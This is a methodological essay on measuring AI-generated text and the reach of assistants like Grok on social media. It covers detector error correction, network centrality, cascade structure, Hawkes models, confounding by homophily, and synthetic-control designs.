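A platform could calculate the exposure share directly by running a detector over its posts and weighting the results by views. Outsiders need volunteers, and Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector* is recruiting them to measure how much AI text appears in their X and LinkedIn feeds. This should provide an estimate from a team that doesn't sell a detector.

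### Whether the web changed as AI text spread

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web. For each month's sample, they measured a feature of the pages, such as the share of factual claims that proved false, and correlated it with that month's AI share. They also asked US adults whether they believed each effect was happening.

| Expected change | Correlation with AI share | *p*-value | Adults who agreed |
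|---|---|---|---|
| Pages become more alike in content | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| Writing becomes more positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
| More factual claims are false | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Pages link less to other sources | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
| Text becomes more padded | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| Writing styles become more alike | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. The null results are weak evidence that AI text had no effect, because with 33 monthly samples a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between AI text and uniform style. Its measure of style was also crude, because it compared the three-character sequences that pages shared, which depend on subject as well as style.

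The significant results don't show that AI text caused the changes. The AI share rose through most of the period, so it will correlate with anything else that rose. If the Archive's new websites included more shops and promotional pages each year, the web would have become more cheerful and more uniform even if people had written every word. Neighbouring months in a rising series also have similar values, so the 33 months contain less information than 33 independent observations, and the *p*-values are probably too small. Correlating the month-to-month changes would be a stricter test.

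Comparing AI pages with human pages avoids the problem of shared trends, but the two groups may contain different kinds of text. Dolezal and colleagues found that the average positive-sentiment score was 107% higher for AI pages. This may be because people use assistants more for advertising copy, which is positive in tone whoever writes it.

### Short posts, edited drafts and new models

Many posts are too short to classify. Dolezal and colleagues tested a detector called Binoculars on texts of one to ten words, and it flagged 62% of the AI texts and 35% of the human ones. The correction formula divides by the difference between these rates, which is only 0.27, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of nearly four points in the estimate. Three of the four prevalence studies therefore set a minimum length. Longer posts were more likely to be AI-generated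 on four of the five platforms Pangram studied, which suggests that its 13.8% figure overstates the share among posts of every length.

The total depends on whether AI-assisted text is counted. Spero reports that 23.9% of long articles on X were fully AI-generated and another 22.9% were AI-assisted, so the AI share is 24% without assisted articles and 47% with them. The 35% from Dolezal and colleagues includes assisted text, while Pangram's 41% for long LinkedIn posts doesn't, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The correction formula also treats every text as wholly human or wholly AI. A detector will miss more of the lightly edited texts, so a single detection rate can't describe them all.

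A detector can lose accuracy as models change. Sun and colleagues tested one that OpenAI had built to recognise GPT-2 text, and it classified only 61.5% of newer texts correctly. Their own detector was at least 92.5% accurate on text from models not included in its training. Dolezal and colleagues tested Pangram on models up to GPT-4o, released in 2024, so those tests are weak evidence of its detection rate on text from 2026. An evaluation that tracks AI text over several years should remeasure the detection rate for each period, using new text from the assistants people are using at the time. Otherwise a change in the detector's accuracy could be mistaken for a change in how much people use AI.

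Watermarks could reduce the need to judge by style. A developer can make its model favour certain word choices according to a secret key, and anyone with the key can test a text for the pattern. A watermark could also identify the developer, which current detectors don't do. But rewriting a text can weaken or remove the pattern, and Dolezal and colleagues doubt that laws requiring watermarks will be adequate because they are so easy to circumvent.

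### Naming the assistant

None of the four studies estimates how much of the flagged text came from each assistant, which is a serious gap when evaluating a single assistant. Pangram performed about equally well on text from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which helps in estimating the total but not each assistant's share.

Researchers can train a classifier to distinguish assistants, but its mistakes would distort the estimates for less popular assistants most. Suppose that ChatGPT wrote 90 of 100 AI posts and Grok wrote 10, and that the classifier mislabels 10% of each assistant's posts as the other's (again, invented numbers). It would attribute 18 posts to Grok, nine of which ChatGPT wrote. The classifier would also need retraining whenever a company released a new model, and users could mislead it by asking an assistant to write in a different style.

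A developer is better placed to make this estimate because it could search public posts for passages that match its assistant's logged answers, although this would intrude on users' privacy and miss text that people had reworded.

### Authorship and influence

Even an exact count of the posts an assistant wrote would not measure its influence. A LinkedIn executive quoted by Fortune (2026) noted that many people use AI to refine their own thoughts. If someone asks an assistant to tidy up an opinion they already hold, the assistant's effect, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), is close to zero when *Y* is the position they state, but may be large when *Y* is their tone. Someone who asks for an opinion on an unfamiliar subject may take the position itself from the assistant. A person writing in a second language might not have posted without help, so the assistant would have changed who takes part. A detector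 could give all three posts the same score, whereas the chat logs would show what each person asked for and any draft they supplied.

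## Measuring an assistant's position in the network

Network analysis describes where an assistant sits among the people in a conversation, while view counts and detectors measure how much of its output is present. Researchers treat each account as a node and link two accounts when one has replied to, mentioned, reposted or followed the other. They then calculate each account's centrality, a number for how well placed it is in the network.

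### Choosing the links

Each kind of link records a different act. A mention of Grok is usually a question, while a repost of its answer shows that answer to the reposter's followers. A follow makes an account's future posts more likely to appear in the follower's feed, and a reply can be anything from thanks to abuse.

The choice of network can change which accounts appear important. Beskow and Carley (2020), in *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13*, analysed 206 million tweets about COVID-19 and ranked accounts by the same centrality measure in a mention network and a retweet network. Politicians, broadcasters and public health bodies dominated the mention ranking. The retweet ranking had a few famous names at the top, followed by dozens of little-known partisan accounts. Their software classed 33 of the top 50 accounts in the retweet network as bot-like, but only four of the top 50 in the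 mention network. Three of those four were the broadcasters Fox News, MSNBC and CBS News.

An account's prominence can also differ between networks when no bots are involved. *Who Leads in the Shadows?* (2025) compared networks of Democratic members of the US Congress on Bluesky. Representatives Delia Ramirez and Emanuel Cleaver were highly central in the mention network but less prominent in the follower network.

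Follower networks are also slow to collect. When Beskow and Carley did their work, Twitter let most researchers download 5,000 followers a minute, so collecting the 2.7 million followers of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have taken nine hours. Replies, mentions and reposts come with the posts, so most studies use those instead.

Comparisons between platforms are risky when the links differ. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that 42.8% of follow links were reciprocated on Chirper, a social network populated by AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 1% of comment links were reciprocated on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The difference doesn't show that Chirper's agents are more sociable, because a follow is a single action that lasts until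 someone undoes it, while Price and colleagues could retrieve only comments made directly on posts. Their network therefore omitted any answers that authors gave underneath those comments.

The direction of a link also matters. Most of these studies draw an arrow from the account that acts to the account it responds to, so a retweet points from the retweeter to the original author. The arrow shows the direction of attention, which is opposite to the flow of information. If the arrows were reversed, an account that retweets 500 others and is never retweeted itself would have 500 incoming links instead of none.

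### What each measure captures

**Degree** is the number of other accounts an account is directly linked to. In a directed network, in-degree counts incoming links and out-degree counts outgoing ones. Dividing degree by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of accounts, normalises it to between 0 and 1.

**Betweenness** was designed to find brokers, the accounts that connect groups with little other contact. For account *v* in an undirected network, it is

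*B*(*v*) = [2 / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))] × Σ σ(*s*,*t*|*v*) / σ(*s*,*t*)

Here σ(*s*,*t*) is the number of shortest paths between accounts *s* and *t*, and σ(*s*,*t*|*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. The sum covers every pair of accounts other than *v*, and the first term scales the result to a maximum of 1.

**Eigenvector centrality** gives more weight to links with well-connected accounts. An account's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, which depend on their own neighbours in turn. **PageRank**, which Google's founders developed to rank webpages, applies a similar idea to directed links:

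*P*(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*n* + *d* × Σ *P*(*u*)/*k*(*u*)

The sum covers every account *u* that links to *v*, *k*(*u*) is the number of accounts *u* links to, and *d* is usually 0.85. Each account divides its score among the accounts it links to, so a mention from an account that mentions few others counts for more.

**A k-core** is the densely connected part of a network. To find it, a researcher removes every account with fewer than *k* links. Removing accounts also removes their links to others, so the researcher repeats this step until every remaining account has at least *k* links to other remaining accounts. An account's core number is the highest *k* at which it remains.

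The five measures above use only the pattern of links. Generalized harmonic influence centrality and the #DebateNight influence score also include a model of how opinions or posts spread. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* used generalized harmonic influence centrality to estimate the daily impact of bots.

### Ten users who never meet

Suppose ten users each tag an assistant once, in ten separate threads, and never interact with each other. The mention network is then a star with the assistant at the center.

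| Measure | Assistant | Each user |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 10 | 1 |
| Normalised betweenness | 1 | 0 |
| Eigenvector centrality (highest score set to 1) | 1 | 0.32 |
| PageRank (arrows from users to assistant) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Core number | 1 | 1 |

The ten users form 45 pairs, and the only path between the users in each pair runs through the assistant. Its betweenness is therefore 1, the highest possible, which would normally mean that it controls all communication in the network, but these users don't communicate with each other through it. Someone who asks about a vaccine in one thread never sees what the assistant told someone else about an election in another.

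An assistant can carry material between threads by using one person's post as a source for its answer to someone else. Grok sometimes does this. Migliarini and colleagues describe an answer about illegal guns in Ontario that drew partly on earlier conversations on X. The betweenness score would be 1 whether or not Grok did this.

Betweenness also depends on direction here. If arrows run only from the users to the assistant, no route leads from one user to another, and the assistant's betweenness drops to 0. Adding arrows for the assistant's replies brings it back to 1. The core number is the only measure in the table that doesn't distinguish the assistant from the users, because removing everyone with fewer than two links removes all ten users and leaves the assistant with no links.

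Suppose that only reposts of the assistant's replies count as links to it. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 95% of Grok's replies had no reposts. If each reply has a 5% chance of being reposted, the chance that none of the ten is reposted is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The assistant would then most likely have no links and drop out of the network. If three people had reposted something by one of the ten users, that user would rank first.

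*Talking Wikidata* (2024) found a real case of this kind on the discussion pages of Wikidata, the database behind many Wikipedia fact boxes. A bot had the highest degree and betweenness, even though bots there only answer requests with a single post and don't join conversations. Grok's mention network on X probably has a similar shape. In data from Bobek and colleagues, most users who call on Grok appear only once, and the most active 1% of users account for 8.56% of activity, so a few heavy users can't create most of the network's links.

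### The shape of threads with Grok in them

Migliarini and colleagues built a separate network for each of their threads, linking two participants if one replied to or tagged the other. They then measured transitivity, the probability that A and C interact, given that A interacts with B and B with C. Transitivity is zero in a star-shaped network, and also in a line where each person answers only the one before.

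Most threads had a transitivity close to zero, so they were mainly stars or lines. A smaller set had dense, reciprocal interaction, nearly always among fewer than 20 participants. Larger discussions were less dense, partly because connecting every pair takes 10 links among five people but 4,950 among 100.

The team's collection method also biases the results toward linear threads, because tracing a thread upward from a Grok reply recovers only one branch of the conversation. An argument between two other people in a side branch would be missing. The results fit the idea that users consult Grok without drawing each other into discussion, but complete threads might look considerably denser.

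These figures are averages over the participants in each thread and don't give Grok's own centrality. A researcher could calculate it by joining the threads into one network, but every thread in the collection contains Grok, so Grok would come out as the best-connected account however people on X behaved. A fair ranking would need a sample of conversations chosen without regard to whether Grok was in them.

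### Centrality scores for AI accounts

The AI accounts with published centrality scores in 2026 are mostly agents on sites built for them, not assistants that answer people. Of these sites, Moltbook has attracted the most attention. Price and colleagues analysed 192,410 comments from its first 12 days, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) covers an overlapping period. In both studies, an account called eudaemon_0 had the highest PageRank. Its in-degree was 1,244 in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* but only 423 in Price and colleagues' network, even though their data ended four days later.

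Incomplete data probably explains much of the difference. Moltbook's interface gave Price and colleagues at most 100 comments per post, so the missing links were concentrated on the most popular posts. They warn that their scores for prominent accounts are lower bounds. The two studies may also have defined links differently. Both still ranked the same account first, though with different scores.

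Price and colleagues also show that rankings can overlap very little. They used HITS, which scores accounts separately for giving and receiving attention, and no account was in the top 20 on both scores. In a second network, which linked agents that had posted in the same community, only four accounts were in the top ten for both degree and betweenness. That network linked about 32 million pairs of agents, over 60% of all possible pairs, largely because so many agents had posted in one general forum. Like the callers in the star, most of those pairs had probably never interacted.

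PageRank and in-degree agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.80. But both are calculated from the same incoming comments, so they would be correlated even if no comment had affected anyone. The correlation therefore can't confirm, as Price and colleagues say it does, that popularity is the main driver of influence on Moltbook. It is also unclear how many of the accounts were AI. A security flaw reported at the time suggested that Moltbook did little to check whether an agent or a person was operating an account.

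### How central were Twitter's bots?

Researchers had a similar argument about Twitter bots, which many people blamed for manipulating elections before chatbots became common. In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) studied the Yellow Vest protests in France and the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. They measured an account's centrality by how many retweets it received. Verified accounts were far more central than bots, and bots were only slightly more central than ordinary human accounts.

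Several other studies also found bots at the centre of the network. *Red Bots Do It Better* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019) examined tweets around the 2018 US midterm elections and found that bots appeared to outnumber humans in the inner k-cores of the retweet network. *Down the bot hole* (Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano, 2020) used a longer dataset covering the year before that vote and found that the share of hyperactive bots rose steadily towards the core. *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* reports that the most retweeted 1% of accounts in two communities during Iran's 2021 presidential election had average automation scores of 0.81 and 0.78 out of 1.

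These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured position differently. An ordinary k-core counts links in both directions, so a bot can reach the core by retweeting hundreds of well-connected accounts, even if nobody retweets it. In the year-long midterm data, 81% of bots' posts were retweets. González-Bailón and De Domenico also found that bots retweeted more than expected, but retweeting others did not raise an account's score on their measure. Bots could have been in the core of all these networks without attracting much attention.

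In the year-long midterm data, bots were only about 20% of accounts but wrote the tweets that received 41% of all retweets. Per account, they received nearly three times as many retweets as humans. But bots also posted far more, including 37% of original tweets, so they received only about 1.2 times as many retweets per original tweet. Bots therefore look much more influential in a study that reports retweets per account than in one that reports retweets per original tweet.

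More than a third of human retweets in that data were of bots' posts, but only about 12% of human replies were to bots. But *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* found nearly equal shares, 43% of retweets and 41% of replies.

The comparison group explains much of the rest. González-Bailón and De Domenico put verified accounts with bot-like behaviour, such as news organisations and journalists, into a separate "media" category, which removed the most retweeted automated accounts from the bot group. In the Iranian study, a news agency with automated posting could have contributed to the high scores at the hubs. The midterm studies compared bots with humans, and González-Bailón and De Domenico also found bots slightly ahead of humans.

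Bot detection adds considerable uncertainty. The studies classed between 13% and about 40% of accounts as bots, and Beskow and Carley note that the share in their own data could range from 25% to 48% depending on the tool and threshold. They tested detectors on 200 randomly chosen accounts they had labelled by hand. Botometer, the tool used in both midterm studies, found only 6% of the bots at its usual threshold and 20% at the lower one that *Red Bots Do It Better* adopted, while their own tool found 73%. Their labels are also questionable, because the published accuracy figures imply that they labelled more than 80% of the sample as bots, about twice the share their tool flagged in the full data.

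Grok's public replies are easy to detect because they come from a known account. The other two sources of disagreement remain. Studies could correctly find that Grok is highly central among accounts that people mention but marginal among accounts that people repost. They could also correctly find that it is more central than the typical user but less central than a national newspaper.

### A cheap way of finding where to look

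The main argument for using centrality is that it takes little extra work. Researchers who have collected posts already have the replies, mentions and reposts needed to calculate it, so they don't have to run a survey or experiment. Degree and PageRank are quick to calculate even for millions of accounts. Betweenness is much slower, which is partly why Beskow and Carley chose eigenvector centrality.

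Researchers can follow a trend by recalculating the scores every month only if the definition of a link, the sampling and the platform's rules stay the same. When X limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers, for example, a network built from replies loses links although interest in Grok may not have changed. Normalised scores also tend to fall as a network grows. If 1,000 of 10,000 users call an assistant one month and 1,500 of 20,000 call it the next, its normalised degree drops from about 0.10 to 0.075 while its callers increase by half. On Moltbook, the number of active accounts per day roughly doubled after 4 February 2026 and the density of links roughly halved, a drop that Price and colleagues describe as partly mechanical. Reporting the raw number of callers alongside the score would keep readers from mistaking network growth for a decline in use.

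Centrality is most useful for choosing what to study more closely. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) found that, in the Twitter network around the George Floyd protests, the density of links between bots and humans ranged from 0 to 1 across communities, with a median of 0.104. A single score for the whole network would have hidden the communities where bots and humans were most densely linked. An evaluator could similarly map which communities repost an assistant's answers, then read those threads or run a survey there. For the Gaza photographs, a repost network might have helped an evaluator quickly find the groups spreading Grok's false answer, but it would have missed anyone who posted a screenshot or repeated the claim in their own words.

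Network data can support a claim that more people called on Grok than on any other account in a sample, or that most reposts of its answers came from one political community. It can't show that those people believed the answers, or that they would have said anything different without them. Some studies treat an account's position in the network as evidence of its influence. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of bots during the pandemic, states that an account with higher degree centrality has more influence in its network. González-Bailón and De Domenico are more careful, and write that measuring effects on opinion would require combining the Twitter data with repeated surveys.

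Centrality is a particularly poor basis for comparing assistants. When people publish ChatGPT's drafts under their own names, the links go to those people instead of ChatGPT. Grok would rank above ChatGPT on X even if ChatGPT had written far more of the conversation.

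## Measuring what spreads after an assistant speaks

Centrality summarises an account's links over weeks or months, whereas cascade measures describe the tree of reposts or replies that grows from a single post, called a cascade. To study an assistant, researchers can start the tree at the assistant's reply or at the post it was asked about.

### The size and shape of a cascade

A cascade's size is the number of posts in it, including the first. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest chain from the first post, and its breadth is the largest number of posts at any one step.

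Depth can give the wrong impression of how something spread. If 1,000 people repost a video directly and one of those reposts starts a chain of ten more, the cascade is deep although almost everyone got the video from the same place. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure that depends less on one long chain. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of posts in the tree:

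ν = [1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *n* is the cascade's size and *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of steps between posts *i* and *j*. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction.

Suppose a post gets four reposts. If all four people repost the original directly, the tree is a star. The original is one step from each repost, and the six pairs of reposts are each two steps apart, so the distances for all 10 pairs add up to 16 and average 1.6. If each person reposts from the one before, the tree is a chain, the distances add up to 20 and the average is 2.0.

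| | Star of 5 | Chain of 5 | Star of 100 | Chain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 4 | 1 | 99 |
| Breadth | 4 | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Structural virality | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.98 | 33.7 |

The star of 100 scores almost the same as the chain of five, although it has the same shape as the small star. Bigger cascades also have more room for long chains. An apparent difference in shape between two groups of cascades may therefore be a difference in size. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) reanalysed a collection of Twitter cascades in which false news had appeared to spread in a different pattern from true news. Among cascades of equal size, that difference almost disappeared, but differences between videos, pictures, news stories and petitions remained.

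If cascades from Grok's replies were shallower than those from human replies, the reason could be that fewer people repost Grok. Comparing cascades of the same size would settle this, but few could be compared because hardly any of Grok's replies get even one repost. Large cascades are rare for everyone. Goel and colleagues examined roughly a billion cascades and found that the average size was 1.3 posts and only about one in 4,000 reached 100.

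### Trees that the platform hides

X attributes every repost to the original post, even when the reposter found it through someone else. Every repost cascade in the raw data is therefore a star, so its structural virality depends only on its size.

Researchers have to reconstruct the missing links, usually by assuming that each person reposted from whichever of the accounts they follow had shared the post most recently. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, tested how much such assumptions matter by rebuilding about 28,000 Twitter cascades in several ways. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, two reconstructions of the same cascade typically had fewer than a fifth of their links in common. Depth, breadth and structural virality all changed with the method.

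Nobody can check which version is right, because no platform has released the true paths. The assumption that people repost from accounts they follow has also weakened. DeVerna and colleagues cite evidence that at least half of the posts in X's "For You" feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Reply trees don't have this problem, since each reply identifies the post it answers. A researcher who collects the whole thread can directly measure the depth and breadth of the discussion under a Grok reply. Replies are therefore better than reposts for studying the shape of the discussion after an assistant posts, although a long discussion may consist of people telling Grok it is wrong.

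### Averaging over every possible tree

For *#DEBATENIGHT*, an earlier study of bots, Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) collected 6.5 million tweets from the two hours around the first US presidential debate of 2016. They dealt with the hidden links by considering the possible trees for each cascade instead of choosing one. In a cascade of *n* tweets, the second must have come from the first, the third could have come from either of the first two, and so on, which gives (*n* − 1)! possible trees, or 24 for a cascade of five tweets.

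They gave each possible link a probability. For tweet *j* and an earlier tweet *i*, it is

*p*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢe^(−*r*(*t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ)) / Σ *m*ₖe^(−*r*(*t*ⱼ − *t*ₖ))

where *m* is the number of followers of a tweet's author, *t* is the time of the tweet, *r* sets how quickly old tweets lose weight, and the sum covers every tweet before *j*. If the original author has 1,000 followers and the first retweeter, moments later, has 9,000, the next retweet has a 90% chance of having come through the retweeter.

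A tweet's influence is roughly the number of later tweets that descend from it, averaged over all the trees, with uncertain links counting for less. A user's influence is the average influence of their tweets. On a simulated network where the true paths were known, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the correct scores.

Rizoiu and colleagues then compared 17,561 accounts that a detector rated as likely bots with about 500,000 that it rated as very likely human. The average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human, partly because the formula assumes that people with more followers cause more retweets. The average bot had ten times as many followers as the average human, but the median bot had fewer than the median human (190 against 253), so a few very popular accounts probably produced much of the difference. Some of those accounts may not have been bots in the usual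 sense, since the detector often gives high scores to accounts run by organisations.

This finding is compatible with González-Bailón and De Domenico's conclusion that bots were less central than verified accounts, because #DebateNight compared bots with people in general, not with verified accounts. Its score also credits accounts for passing on other people's tweets, whereas González-Bailón and De Domenico's measure gave bots no credit for this. The actor Seth MacFarlane, for example, ranked in the top 0.01% by retweeting, without starting a cascade. The #DebateNight score is also an average per tweet, so an account with two followers reached the top 1% because its only tweet got 18 retweets.

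Rizoiu and colleagues argue that centrality measures only an account's potential to be influential, whereas their score reflects what the account did. But the score still credits users with retweets that might have happened anyway. It would also work poorly for Grok, because people come across Grok's replies in threads, so @grok's follower count is a poor indicator of who saw them.

### Estimating influence from timing

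Self-exciting models, also known as Hawkes models, need no tree at all. They use the times of posts and assume that each post temporarily raises the rate at which others appear:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here λ(*t*) is the expected rate of posting at time *t*, μ is the background rate of posts that nothing in the data triggered, and φ is the extra rate caused by an earlier post at time *t*ᵢ. This extra rate fades as the post ages. Adding up φ over time gives the branching factor, the average number of posts that one post triggers directly.

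With a branching factor of 0.8, a post leads to an average of 0.8 others. Those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) shows how the generations add up to an expected total:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

So each starting post produces an expected cascade of five posts, including itself. This total is very sensitive to the branching factor. It rises to 10 if the factor is 0.9 and has no limit if the factor is 1 or above. *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (2016) uses the branching factor both to describe how viral a cascade is and to predict its final size.

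An evaluator could estimate a branching factor for an assistant's replies, which is the average number of human posts each reply triggers. If that number were 0.1 (an invented figure) and each of those posts started a cascade of five, counting itself, each reply would account for an average of 0.5 posts. Multiplying by the number of replies would give an estimate of how much conversation the assistant generated. The calculation is attractive because it includes indirect effects that repost counts leave out.

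The model infers triggering from timing alone. If the background rate is constant, it has to attribute a burst of posts about breaking news, such as the strikes on Iran, to posts triggering one another. It would therefore overestimate the branching factor even if no user had read another's post. Users were also requesting replies from Grok in the same hours, so many posts would follow those replies, and the model would attribute some of them to Grok.

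Models with a changing background rate reduce this error. *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media* (2018) describes one that separates outside influences from self-excitation, shows that it works on artificial data where the answer is known, and then applies it to Twitter hashtags. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016) treats the popularity of online videos as an ongoing mix of outside attention and users' reactions to it. For an assistant, though, the outside event may be small, such as a popular account linking to a thread. The link would bring in both new comments and new calls to Grok, but it wouldn't appear in any record of the day's news.

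### Why similar people look influential

Suppose Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian jumps too. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses this example to show that many explanations can fit the same observation. Joey may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills may have led each of them to jump. Or they may both have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. Holding Joey back would have kept Ian on the bridge only if Ian jumped because of Joey's example.

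Their general argument concerns unrecorded traits that affect both whom people connect with and what they do. In the Sanders thread, distrust of the senator could be such a trait. If Ann follows Ben, and Ben posts that the photographs came from Yemen, his post is evidence that he distrusts Sanders. Since people tend to follow others with similar views, it is also evidence that Ann does, and is therefore likely to post the claim. Ben's behaviour thus predicts Ann's even if she never sees his post.

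Controlling for Ann's earlier posts doesn't solve the problem, because they are an imperfect measure of her distrust. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve it either. Shalizi and Thomas prove that different combinations of homophily and contagion can produce exactly the same records, so no statistical method can separate the two without further assumptions.

Some researchers had hoped to use the direction of ties to separate influence from similarity. If Ann follows Ben but he doesn't follow her, influence should run from Ben to Ann, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anyone. The apparent effect should have been stronger in the Ben-to-Ann direction in about half of the 5,000 runs, but it was stronger in about 77%, because the people others named as friends differed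 systematically from the people who named them.

The most common reply to this argument is matching. Researchers pair each person whose friend has done something with a similar person whose friends haven't, and treat the remaining difference in behaviour as contagion. Shalizi and Thomas discuss one study that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics. They accept that this removes homophily on those characteristics, but homophily on any trait missing from the list still gets counted as contagion. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, proposed matching followers to test whether contagion weakens and homophily strengthens further down a cascade.

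How well matching works depends on what the researcher can measure. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), available network data is very unlikely to include enough of the relevant traits. Platforms have more to work with, since they hold years of each user's posts and clicks, but even that history may predict poorly how someone will respond to a new claim.

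Shalizi and Thomas suggest alternatives, such as using the communities in a network as a stand-in for hidden traits, or calculating the largest association that homophily alone could produce. If the observed association exceeds that limit, some contagion must have occurred. Showing this much may be the most realistic aim for a study that has only public data about an assistant.

The followers of a user who calls on Grok tend to share that user's views, so comparing them with the general public would make Grok look persuasive regardless of what it wrote. A better comparison would match people who saw Grok's reply with people who opened the same thread but left before reaching it. Only X has the records to do this, and the two groups may still differ because readers who scroll further may be more interested in the argument.

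### Do people attack corrections from Grok less often?

An assistant's reply can also change how people treat the person who invoked it. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, examined 100 corrections of false claims on five subjects, including vaccines and election fraud. Users wrote half of the corrections in their own words and invoked Grok or cited its answer in the other half. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 corrections in users' own words (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack, but none of the 50 that used Grok had.

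Chance can't explain a gap this large. With no attacks in 50 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, while the rate for human-issued corrections is probably between 58% and 83%. The main uncertainty is whether the two groups of corrections were comparable.

Caramancion included a correction only if it had received at least one reply. When a user asks Grok whether a claim is true, Grok's answer is a reply to that user, so it seems to satisfy the rule even if no person responded. A correction by a person normally needed a response from somebody. The 72% is therefore a rate among corrections that people answered, while the Grok group may include many that people ignored. If only five of the 50 Grok corrections drew a human response, seeing no attacks would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to 52% among answered corrections.

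The two groups also did different things. Caramancion counted asking Grok whether a claim was true as a correction, if the context was right. Such a question is milder than telling someone they are wrong, and it might attract fewer insults even if the user put it to another person. People who prefer to ask Grok may also be less combative. The study counted only attacks on the user, so it left out insults aimed at Grok.

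Caramancion acknowledges that the data can't establish cause, but they do give a reason to investigate whether Grok protects people who challenge false claims, which could affect who is willing to join a conversation. A follow-up study could include only corrections with at least one human response and compare questions to Grok with equally polite questions to people.

### A design borrowed from Community Notes

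Research on Community Notes provides a stronger way to estimate what a reply changes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes between March and June 2023. X eventually displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The other 33,321 served as possible comparisons, or donors.

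For each post with a note, the team built a synthetic control, a weighted average of donor posts:

*Ŷ*ᵢ(0) = Σ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ

They chose the weights *w*ⱼ so that the average closely followed the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts for up to 12 hours before the note appeared. After that, the average is an estimate of *Y*(0), how the post would have done without a note. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier. They found no effect during that hour, as expected if the controls were good.

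| | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The totals fell much less because notes arrive late. Notes cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, which implies that about three quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared. Notes that appeared within about 12 hours reduced total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours made almost no difference. On posts with these late notes, views and replies grew faster after the note, perhaps because it drew attention to something people had stopped discussing.

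The earlier *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) used a coarser comparison, of engagement before and after X expanded the feature, and found no reduction that it could attribute to notes. It suggests that the delay before notes appear may be part of the reason. Slaughter and colleagues detected an effect that was hard to see in platform-wide averages because they followed each post from the moment its note appeared.

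They also found that noted posts spread less deeply and had lower structural virality than synthetic controls that grew by the same amount, while breadth was similar. This suggests that notes had more effect on people who came across a post through a chain of reposts than on those who got it directly from the author. This finding is less certain than the fall in reposts because, unlike the repost counts, it depends on repost trees that the team reconstructed from who follows whom, the method that DeVerna and colleagues criticise.

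Researchers could adapt the design to Grok by treating Grok's first answer under a post as the equivalent of the note, and using posts where users called Grok but got no answer as the donors. The synthetic control would match how fast each post was spreading before the answer, which would correct for much of the bias from users calling Grok into busy threads. It wouldn't correct for events that happened at the same time as the answer, such as a broadcaster publishing its own fact-check.

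Grok's answers will probably affect reposts much less than notes do. X displays a note on the post itself, so almost everyone who sees the post can see the note, whereas a Grok answer with a few dozen views can hardly affect a post with tens of thousands. Researchers would be most likely to find an effect if they studied posts where many users had called Grok and received the same verdict. They would also need to analyse "true" and "false" verdicts separately, because "true" may encourage reposts and "false" discourage them, leaving an average effect near zero. For the Sanders thread, the share of later replies that repeated the Yemen claim would be a more useful measure than reposts.

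Limited access to data is another obstacle. Slaughter and colleagues recorded each post's counts every five minutes for three weeks, but had to stop when X closed its research interface in June 2023 and began charging prices they considered prohibitive. X could run the same analysis from its own records.

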